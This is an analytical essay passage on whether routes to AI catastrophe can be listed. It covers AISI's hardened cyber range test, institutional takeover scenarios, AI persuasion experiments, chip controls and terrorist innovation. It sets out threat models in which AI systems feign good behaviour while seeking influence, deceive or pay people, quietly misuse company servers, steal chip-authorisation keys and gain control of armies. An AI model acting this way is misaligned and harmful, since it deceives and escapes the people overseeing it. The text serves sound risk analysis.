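In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of something close to the repaired version of the claim. Its Zero Energy range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning its designers had considered how someone might attack it and built it accordingly. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find.

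*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in all 12 of its runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve successes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance if its true success rate were below about 78%. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

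The models had a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The need for experiments was hardly an obstacle, at least in software, because the models could easily run their own.

However, Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. The network was also small and unusual, with no real users or cloud services, and some standard protections were off for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

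That error weakens the test as a measure of how models perform against a well-built network, since nobody knows how often they would have succeeded without the extra access. But it is also a good example of what the open-list side warns about. Specialists spent five months on a small network, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, and it still contained an unintended opening. Larger networks with many more people working on them presumably contain more of them.

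Other evidence points to limits. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said in November 2026 that none of the weaknesses exploited in a recent wave of AI-assisted attacks were new. But this statement is weak evidence about what the best models could do against a target that had fixed its known weaknesses, because attackers have little reason to look for new ones while so many organisations leave old ones open.

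The surprise was also limited to the particular route, which AISI's staff did not foresee. The outcome, an intruder gaining control of a company's network, is on standard lists of cyber risks. The result is strong evidence that current AI can find attack plans that capable assessors missed, but almost none that AI will discover a new category of harm.

### How far software resembles the physical world

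Software gives a clever attacker unusual advantages. The attacker loses little when an attempt fails, gets feedback within seconds, and can often practise on a copy of the target. Herley notes that security specialists often justify treating every possible attack as one that will happen by pointing out how little attackers lose by trying, in contrast to criminals in the physical world. A physical attacker has to buy things, wait for results and risk arrest, and may get only one attempt. Even with free materials and nobody trying to stop them, most of the novices in the virology trial did not finish the core tasks.

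Yet the AISI network was vulnerable partly because it had many interacting parts, and its designers did not fully understand how they would behave together. Hospitals, power grids and governments are like this too, and nobody has written down all their rules. They also run on software, so an AI that can break into networks may gain control of physical equipment without having to build any.

The resemblance is weakest where an attacker needs a scarce material such as enriched uranium, which searching through more options cannot produce. It is closer where the attacker needs only access or permission, because people grant those every day, often to strangers, and can grant them to an AI.

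## Gaining power through human institutions

Companies, governments and armies already control most of the world's money, factories and weapons. An AI that gained authority over these institutions, or a person who gained it with AI's help, would not have to build or steal those resources. Takeover through institutions is therefore the strongest proposed counterexample to the claim that every route to catastrophe depends on a few scarce materials. Many of the steps would also be legal and ordinary, such as winning contracts, giving advice, paying wages and arguing in public.

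### Delegation under competition

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. An AI can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the advice was good. Institutions that rely on AI may therefore improve what they measure at the expense of what they want. For example, a police force might lower reported crime by discouraging complaints. People could correct such measures for a while, but Christiano expects the system to become too complicated for them to follow. Because they would also be getting richer, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

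Christiano also worries that training will produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would behave well as long as that was the best way to gain more influence. Eventually people might depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once, and the systems would then have little reason to keep cooperating. This could happen without violence. For example, military leaders might issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it, and that the systems they would use to respond ignore them too.

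Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI sought power. They say institutions serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and about 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, which gives workers money to spend on what they want. If AI did most of this work, a government could fund and defend itself without keeping its citizens educated, prosperous or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

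Both accounts use competition to explain why people would let this happen. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm's staff study every recommendation before acting on it, while the other firm follows its AI blindly. Once the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

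Trading suits this argument unusually well because speed matters so much. Even there, firms with too little oversight sometimes lose out to competitors. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes when faulty software sent out unintended orders. The pressure to delegate also depends on how much oversight slows a firm down. If checking an AI's work reduced a firm's growth from 10% a year to 8%, a rival that started at the same size and checked nothing would be only about 1.4 times as large after 20 years, so regulators would have a good deal of time to act. But if checking made the firm a hundred times slower, it might not survive the first year.

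### Coups that need fewer people

Someone who wants to seize a government by force normally needs help from soldiers, police officers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could seize power by replacing the people whose refusal would have stopped it with AI.

Suppose a coup needs 100 people, and each independently has a 95% chance of cooperating. The chance that all 100 cooperate is about 0.6%. If AI that always obeyed replaced 90 of them, the chance would rise to about 60%. Real people watch what others do, so refusals tend to cluster, and a coup can succeed despite some of them. Still, a government that automates its police or army for ordinary reasons, such as cost, may remove the need for human cooperation, a safeguard that nobody deliberately designed.

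An AI that reliably refused to help with a coup would restore the safeguard, and might even strengthen it, since every copy would refuse. The people to watch would then be those who can train or alter the model. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a human coup would probably make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. If so, precautions against human plotters also partly protect against AI takeover.

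### Many ordinary workers and some money

The last section's argument depended on a superior optimizer. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of it. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has just finished training can run a great many:

copies = computing power used in training ÷ computing power needed to run one copy for a year

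Karnofsky uses estimates from an earlier report by Cotra to calculate that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that these copies work together and want to overthrow humanity. They could recruit people through deception, threats or promises of good treatment after the takeover. Those people could rent buildings and servers in their own names, so an AI headquarters would look to the authorities like an ordinary business. The copies might also use a company's servers for their own purposes while appearing to do the company's work.

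The number of copies is an estimate, but the assumption that they would all cooperate matters more. Copies of one model might find it easier to coordinate than people do, but they would also share weaknesses, so a method that exposed one of them might expose them all. Karnofsky's route also ends in force, because by "defeat" he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The copies would eventually need to get weapons through human institutions, and those weapons would still have to exist.

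Hiring people is simpler than persuading them to join a cause. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and pay people to do what it needed. With $100 million it could pay a thousand people $100,000 each for a year, which is enough to staff a medium-sized company but far too little for an army. People working for wages are also less loyal than people who share a belief.

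### Experiments on persuasion

RAND thought an AI would need persuasion, among other capabilities, to cause extinction. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) later tested how persuasive 19 models were in conversations with almost 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. The same methods made the models less accurate.

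A second project compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a policy, discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and rate their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight hours preparing. The best performers won up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

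The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. AI also raised more than three times as much for a charity as canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity before.

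In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade some of 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. AI mainly got signatures from people who already agreed with the petition, so it may be better at mobilising supporters than at winning over opponents.

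All these people were paid to have the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

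| What the AI did | Effect compared with a control group |
|---|---|
| Argued openly for a policy in one conversation | 12.9 points more agreement; 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Asked people to sign a petition | 12.8 points more likely to sign in one experiment, 19.7 in another |
| Asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity | 21 pence more per person; no detectable effect on a new donation months later |
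| Argued openly about a basic income in one conversation | 21 points more support for the AI's side |
| Argued secretly about a basic income for eight weeks | 1 point more support, which could be chance |

The secret campaign was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged people to discuss economics. Users also became slightly more likely to consider the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably have changed more minds, but would also have been easier to catch.

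The number of people reached also limits the effect of open persuasion. If one citizen in twenty had a conversation that moved their opinion by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points, and only 0.1 points of that shift would remain several months later. That might decide a close election, but it is far less influence than controlling a country would require.

These results are less reassuring about officials. A minister who asks an AI for policy advice raises the subject unprompted, and may do so every day. An AI might also need to persuade only a few people with authority rather than millions of voters. However, signing a petition takes almost no effort, while an official who gives up real power may lose their career. None of these experiments tested whether AI could persuade anyone to give up such power.

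### How much institutions have delegated

In 2025 Albania's government appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. The prime minister promised that it would make public procurement completely free of corruption, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*. But the German broadcaster DW quoted an IT specialist who called Diella "just a chatbot", and found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role.

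Less conspicuous uses of AI may matter more. The Albanian government planned to give 83 members of parliament each an AI assistant by the end of 2026, which would brief them on missed sessions and suggest responses in debates. The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) points out that an AI which sorts and frames information makes many small decisions that politicians do not directly oversee. Ministers who make every final decision themselves may still depend on an AI to understand their options.

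American agencies are under pressure to reduce human checks. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). AI also has a growing role in writing federal regulations, and *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse 2026) describes concerns that agencies will find their decisions harder to explain and defend. These reports are evidence of the pressure that Christiano and Kulveit describe, but they don't measure how many decisions AI now makes.

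The public's use of AI adds to the workload. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, from 11 jurisdictions, in which AI helped cause a surge in applications, complaints or other requests. Some German social courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before, and largely blamed AI-generated claims. An overwhelmed office might use AI to read the AI-written requests. But Schmitz and colleagues think governments can probably stop most such surges. They think fees are among the quickest remedies, although fees make public services harder for poorer people to use. So governments seem to have options other than giving AI more work.

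### Taking control with few deaths

The Existential Risk Observatory uses the Netherlands in 1940 to argue that an attacker can gain control without killing many people. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million, and the Netherlands then surrendered. On this view, an AI would only have to demonstrate its strength and disable enough of its opponents' ability to resist, and any further killing could come after it had gained control.

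The figure leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the fighting, but adding them would still give less than 0.1%. A more serious problem is that the Dutch surrendered to an invading army that was threatening to bomb more cities. The example is good evidence that taking control can involve few deaths, but not that it requires little physical force. Even apparently legal seizures of power are often backed by force. When the German parliament voted in March 1933 to let Hitler's government make laws without it, Nazi stormtroopers stood in and around the building.

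The German occupation after the Dutch surrender supports the institutional argument better. The occupiers governed largely through the existing civil service, and most officials stayed in their jobs. The population registers those officials kept helped the occupiers find Dutch Jews, and the Nazis murdered about 100,000 of them. Most of the killing came after the takeover and relied on ordinary administration. The occupation ended because foreign armies defeated Germany, but a worldwide AI takeover would leave no foreign army to do the same.

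Physical force therefore still matters, but an AI might not need its own. If people delegate a task willingly, force becomes important only when they try to take it back, and by then the AI may be running the police and army whose help they would need.

### Chokepoints made of rules

Gaining power through institutions has no obvious essential input comparable to uranium for nuclear weapons, apart from the computing hardware that any AI needs. But institutions do have points where a few people or rules control a great deal.

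Command authority is one of them. Only certain people may order an army to attack, and a government can require several of them to confirm an order before weapons will fire. This would make it harder for an AI, or a single plotter, to start a war, but it would help much less if an AI had misled everyone who had to confirm the order. It also doesn't ensure that forces carry out a lawful order, which they fail to do in Christiano's example.

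Elections give citizens a regular chance to remove a government, so anyone who wants lasting power has to keep winning them, cancel them or make them unimportant. Kulveit and colleagues mainly fear the last. Protecting elections from tampering would not prevent the future they describe, in which people still vote and politicians still formally decide, but the politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them.

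Payment systems could limit an AI's ability to hire people, since banks generally have to identify their customers. An AI would need a person to open an account for it, or a currency that does not require an account. Investigators could then look for businesses whose owners cannot explain what the business does. But an AI that works for a legitimate company may already have permission to spend its money, and the AI's payments would look normal because most of them would be normal.

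The law also restricts who can own property, sign contracts and hold office. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* notes that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, which is partly why people regard the appointment of Diella, an AI, as symbolic. Such rules can stop an AI from holding power in its own name, but an AI adviser needs no legal status to exercise power if the officeholder always follows its advice.

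These safeguards are worth having, especially against a small group of human plotters, who need to give orders and move money. But the safeguards all depend on people to enforce them, and people can remove them in a way they can't remove a nuclear bomb's need for fissile material. For example, a parliament can vote to give an AI legal personhood.

### Slow, visible and reversible

A common objection is that gaining power this way would take years, during which people would notice and change course. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. They show society moving towards disaster without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict and organised resistance. People also react to what they expect a technology to do, sometimes before it can do it. Jedlička concludes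 that events could branch, reverse or change suddenly.

Kulveit and colleagues reply to a similar objection by arguing that losses in one area weaken resistance in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. If governments respond by supporting people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Christiano expects that some countries would slow down, and would then fall behind economically and militarily.

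Neither side has shown how strong these forces are. History supports Jedlička's claim that people resist, but resistance does not always succeed. Conflict could also make things worse, because a government that fears losing a war may hand decisions to AI sooner. Christiano thinks an unrecoverable failure would probably come during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack.

It is also easier to see that an institution uses AI than to see who is in charge. An official who approves every AI recommendation may be supervising carefully or may no longer understand the AI, and the records would look the same. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, for example, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. An institution could also hold regular drills in which staff overrule the AI or work without it, which would reveal a loss of control before a real disagreement did.

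MIRI's essay argues that switching AI off would be possible but politically very difficult. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost money and endanger lives, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. If AI helped a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing it would let 100 more patients die every week. Few politicians would accept those deaths to avert a danger that experts still disputed.

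The comparison exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because people rarely have to choose between keeping every AI and switching them all off. The hospital could replace a suspect system with a competitor's, or return one department at a time to human control. But returning a department to human control requires staff who still know how to do the work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI will soon replace. An institution can keep enough trained people to run without AI, but it has to keep paying them, and a competitor that doesn't will have lower costs.

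## Computing hardware as a chokepoint shared by all AI routes

Even if nobody can count the routes to catastrophe, every route that depends on advanced AI also depends on specialised chips, electricity and the data centres that bring them together. This applies to an AI that breaks into networks or helps to design a pathogen, and also to one that gains power by giving advice or paying wages, which may never need a dangerous material. Some people therefore propose controlling these shared inputs instead of guarding against each route separately.

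In the hypothetical attack with 2,000 plans, hardware would be an extra stage in front of the other four. Blocking that stage would stop every plan that needs a new AI, including plans nobody has thought of, and defenders would not have to guess what the AI might want. But this works only if dangerous AI takes a lot of hardware and the people who control the supply are willing to withhold it. It also would not prevent catastrophes that people could cause without AI.

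### Few suppliers

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip, and a factory makes it using lithography machines, which print the circuit onto silicon with light. A few companies dominate each step, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Low, Turner and Dean's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026). The last row comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

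| Step | Leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | 65.5% of AI computing power shipped in late 2025 |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Older lithography (immersion deep ultraviolet, or DUV) | ASML (Netherlands) | 98.7% of the market |
| The most advanced lithography (extreme ultraviolet, or EUV) | ASML | All commercial machines |
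| Ownership of AI chips | Five US companies | 71% of computing power at the end of 2025 |

TSMC's figure covers chips of every kind, so it probably understates the company's share of the most advanced ones. Electricity is easier to get from other suppliers than advanced chips are, but the amounts needed are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates that the chips it tracks would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power use.

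China is the most likely source of a second supply. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that mass production of Chinese immersion machines has begun. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML, and notes that China's EUV prototype has not made any chips. A Chinese startup promises to commercialise an EUV light source within three to five years, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade.

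Low and colleagues forecast large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s and of EUV machines in the late 2030s. The new production line doesn't contradict this forecast, because commercial production can begin many years after the first working machines. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin commercial production with EUV until 2019.

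Concentrated supply makes it possible to control AI chips, but it doesn't give anyone a motive to do so. The five big chip owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, develop advanced AI, rent chips to companies that do, or both. Existing export controls are mainly meant to hold back China, and they change with trade policy. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reported that Nvidia was preparing to sell China a more advanced chip than the one whose sales had paused after earlier restrictions.

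### Training a model and running one

Training creates a model. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until the model performs well. Running the model means using the finished weights, which takes far less work. There is a common rule of thumb for a model with N weights that learns from D tokens (pieces of text, often about the length of a short word):

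operations to train ≈ 6 × N × D

operations to produce one token ≈ 2 × N

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one H100 would need about 475 years to train the model, and 10,000 would need about 17 days. But two H100s have enough memory to hold the finished model if each weight takes up one byte.

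The best current models take much more training than this, but they too take far less computing power to run than to train. A government that kept anyone from secretly gathering 10,000 chips could prevent the training run, but it would not stop someone with two chips and a copy of the weights from running the model.

### Treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and more computing power usually produces a more capable model, just as more fissile material can produce a bigger explosion. The paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

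Under one proposal, governments would know where every high-end chip is. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer, and even trusted owners would have to report each resale or move. Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with the records and confirm that old chips had been disposed of, so that nobody could quietly resell them. Changes to firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could make a chip stop working unless it is regularly authorised, or let it connect only to approved chips.

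A chip could also show roughly where it is. A computer at a known location sends it a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip can't be more than 150 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and replies from another computer nearby. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that firmware won't provide perfect security, but they expect it to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

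These controls are aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. To deter a superpower, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage. A country that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to hack the project or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. This also depends on large data centres being hard to hide, but it risks war and gives little protection against a project whose danger the rivals don't recognise.

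Kapoor and Narayanan deny that AI has a physical bottleneck comparable to uranium, and they are right about at least two important differences. Every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, while a model that took 10,000 chips to train is a file that people can copy. Physics also sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling.

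### Smuggled chips

The export controls on China are the best available test of whether governments can keep track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total AI computing power. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes an alleged scheme that used false documents and dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner in California.

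Whether the controls have failed depends on their purpose. If the aim is to keep China behind, they have probably helped. The median estimate of smuggled compute is only about 3% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then, and Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to close much of the gap. If the aim is to stop anyone from training a dangerous system, the total amount smuggled matters more than its share of world sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that xAI, a leading American developer, had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about as many as had been smuggled. The smuggled chips presumably went to many buyers who could not easily combine them, but the imaginary training run would need only 1.5% of them.

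Inspections would work best for the biggest sites. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which is plausible for a site that uses as much power as a city. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 11 megawatts, and their building might look like any other data centre from above. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so confirming that a chip is in an approved country doesn't establish who is using it.

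### The same ability from less hardware

From 2012 to 2023, better training methods roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models every eight months. If that pace continued, the number of chips needed after t months would be:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 440 in three years and 55 in five. The chips would also be better value for money, which Epoch AI estimates has historically improved by about 30% a year. A small group might benefit less than these figures suggest, because some new methods may help mainly in very large training runs.

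Controlling hardware therefore delays rogue groups. Suppose governments held them to a thousandth of the computing power that leading companies use. If these groups learned the same methods, they would reach any given ability about 80 months after the leaders. At a hundredth, the delay would be about 53 months. Several years is a long time to prepare defences, but to keep the delay from running out, governments would have to track smaller and smaller purchases. Eventually they would have to check universities and small businesses, and would get too many false alarms, as people who screen orders for ordinary laboratory equipment do.

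People disagree about how far the requirement could fall. Some expect a future AI, built on different principles from today's, to match a person while running on about one chip. The human brain is good evidence that something like this is possible. It runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years of growing up, compared with about 4,600 for the imaginary training run. But the brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how soon people or AI could find a design that learns as efficiently.

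Sceptics reply that the first versions of a technology are usually inefficient. The first dangerous system would then need a lot of hardware even if later ones did not, and guarding data centres could work until those later systems arrived. I find this more likely than a sudden jump to one chip, but it is a guess about a technology that doesn't exist yet. If a superintelligence could ever run on a home computer, controlling large data centres would achieve very little.

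### Models that anyone can download

Someone who wants to misuse AI usually has no reason to train a model, because developers have already published the weights of many capable ones. Epoch AI considers open-weight models such as DeepSeek's not too far behind the best in quality. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, and Hendrycks and colleagues call dangerous weights "irreversibly proliferated" once they are public. They want countries to agree not to release models as capable as expert virologists, and they propose this control on information alongside controls on chips.

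New restrictions on chip sales would hardly limit the use of a model that is already public. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and a person running one model needs a tiny fraction of the rest. Chips that people already own will keep working for years. Interest in running models on Chinese chips is also growing, according to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*.

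Hardware still limits scale. Two chips may be enough to get advice from a model, but not to run the enormous workforce Karnofsky describes.

| Danger | What control of chips could do |
|---|---|
| A company trains a far more capable system | Prevent it, if the chips' owners or their governments agree |
| A small group trains its own version of today's best model | Delay it, perhaps by years |
| Millions of AI copies work together | Limit how many can run |
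| One person misuses a model that is already public | Almost nothing |

### Whether AI could undo the control

A capable AI could weaken the control by finding better training methods. If AI researchers cut the halving time from eight months to four, the 80-month delay would shrink to 40. Their experiments would need computing power, which would slow them somewhat, but software research has few other physical steps.

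AI would probably have more trouble speeding up chipmaking. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and Low and colleagues stress that toolmakers and chipmakers must work together for a long time before commercial production succeeds. But an AI that didn't care about cost might avoid these machines. Electron beams can draw finer patterns than EUV light with simpler equipment, but they are too slow for commercial mass production. ASML's monopoly therefore depends partly on other methods being unprofitable rather than physically impossible.

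Firmware looks easier to attack, because a system for authorising chips would rely on software and secret keys. OpenAI's models have already broken into AISI's hardened network. An AI that stole the keys could authorise its own hardware. An AI could also have people rent chips for it, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

Yet regular authorisation is also the measure most likely to help against an AI that is already running, because its chips would stop when their permission expired. Deciding who should give that permission is difficult. If several governments all had to renew it, any one of them could stop a dangerous system quickly, but could also shut down a rival's economy. If a majority were enough, no single government could abuse this power, but an emergency stop would need wide agreement. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, so the companies paying for them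 would probably resist either arrangement.

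## What the record of terrorist innovation shows

Terrorism is the best-documented case of intelligent attackers facing defenders who work from lists. Terrorists have been trying to get past airport checkpoints and embassy walls for more than half a century, and researchers have counted their attempts. There is no such record for AI, because nobody has yet watched one try to get around a full set of controls on chips, pathogens and weapons materials.

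The record is evidence on two questions that are easy to confuse: how often attackers use new methods, and whether anyone had foreseen those methods. Attackers might rarely try anything new but surprise everyone when they do, or they might innovate all the time using methods that some official wrote down years before. Only a method that nobody had foreseen counts against the completeness of a list.

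### Mostly guns and bombs

START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps the Global Terrorism Database, which covers attacks around the world since 1970. *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) sorts by weapon 168,003 attacks from the first 50 years the database covers. Explosives accounted for 48.8% and firearms for 26.8%. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together accounted for 0.2%, or a few hundred attacks. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that bombings made up over half the attacks in a separate database, which covers attacks involving more than one country.

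These shares are a poor guide to catastrophes. The average attack in the Maryland data killed about two people, but al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September 2001, which the database counts as four of its 168,003, killed almost 3,000, nearly 1% of all the deaths in half a century. The database also leaves out plots that never reached an attempt, so it probably understates how many groups have wanted unusual weapons.

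Adam Dolnik, who studies terrorist groups, has tried to explain why most of them change so little. His *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007) reviews a century of tactics and compares four very different organisations. His later chapter, *Terrorist Innovation* (2016), counts even an improvement to an existing capability as innovation. Terrorists do innovate by this broad definition, but mostly by copying and adapting. Dolnik concludes that their technologies are "never completely new" and that the changes have been incremental, not radical.

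One reason is that simple weapons work. START found that in the United States between 1970 and 2014, 40.2% of attacks with firearms killed someone, compared with 4.3% of other attacks. The gap exaggerates the advantage of guns, since people who set fires or plant bombs often mean only to damage property. Still, a group that wants to kill has an easy way to do it, and it can lose money, members and secrecy if an experiment fails. Suppose a familiar method works half the time and does 10 units of damage when it succeeds, while a new one works once in a hundred attempts but does 400. The familiar method does 5 units of damage on average and the new one 4, so even a group that wanted to do as much damage as possible would have no reason to switch.

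Drones are the main recent exception. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (a case study with the same title as Dolnik's book), finds armed groups using them in almost every modern conflict zone. This fits Dolnik's account, because armies and hobbyists had drones first. Their spread also shows how fast groups can take up a method once it works. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, notes that news coverage lets other groups adopt an innovation without developing it themselves. So even if very few groups innovate, defenders may soon face many imitators.

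### A rich group with large ambitions

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had far more money than most terrorist groups, some scientifically trained members and a leader who predicted the end of the world. In the early 1990s it set up a biological weapons programme, which Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the most extensive yet found outside a government. The programme failed, and its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. In March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, still far less harm than the cult had hoped to cause.

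*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the difficulties the cult ran into, drawing on accounts from insiders, some of whom were interviewed on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought the difference between the cult's chemical and biological programmes was largely practical. He said that a suitably trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

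This is good evidence that money and determination don't replace skilled handling, though it comes from one group three decades ago. Bleek's conclusion is less comforting, because the cult kept trying despite repeated failures until police raids stopped it. A group that kept going longer, or had better help working out why each attempt failed, might have done more harm, and AI might provide that kind of help.

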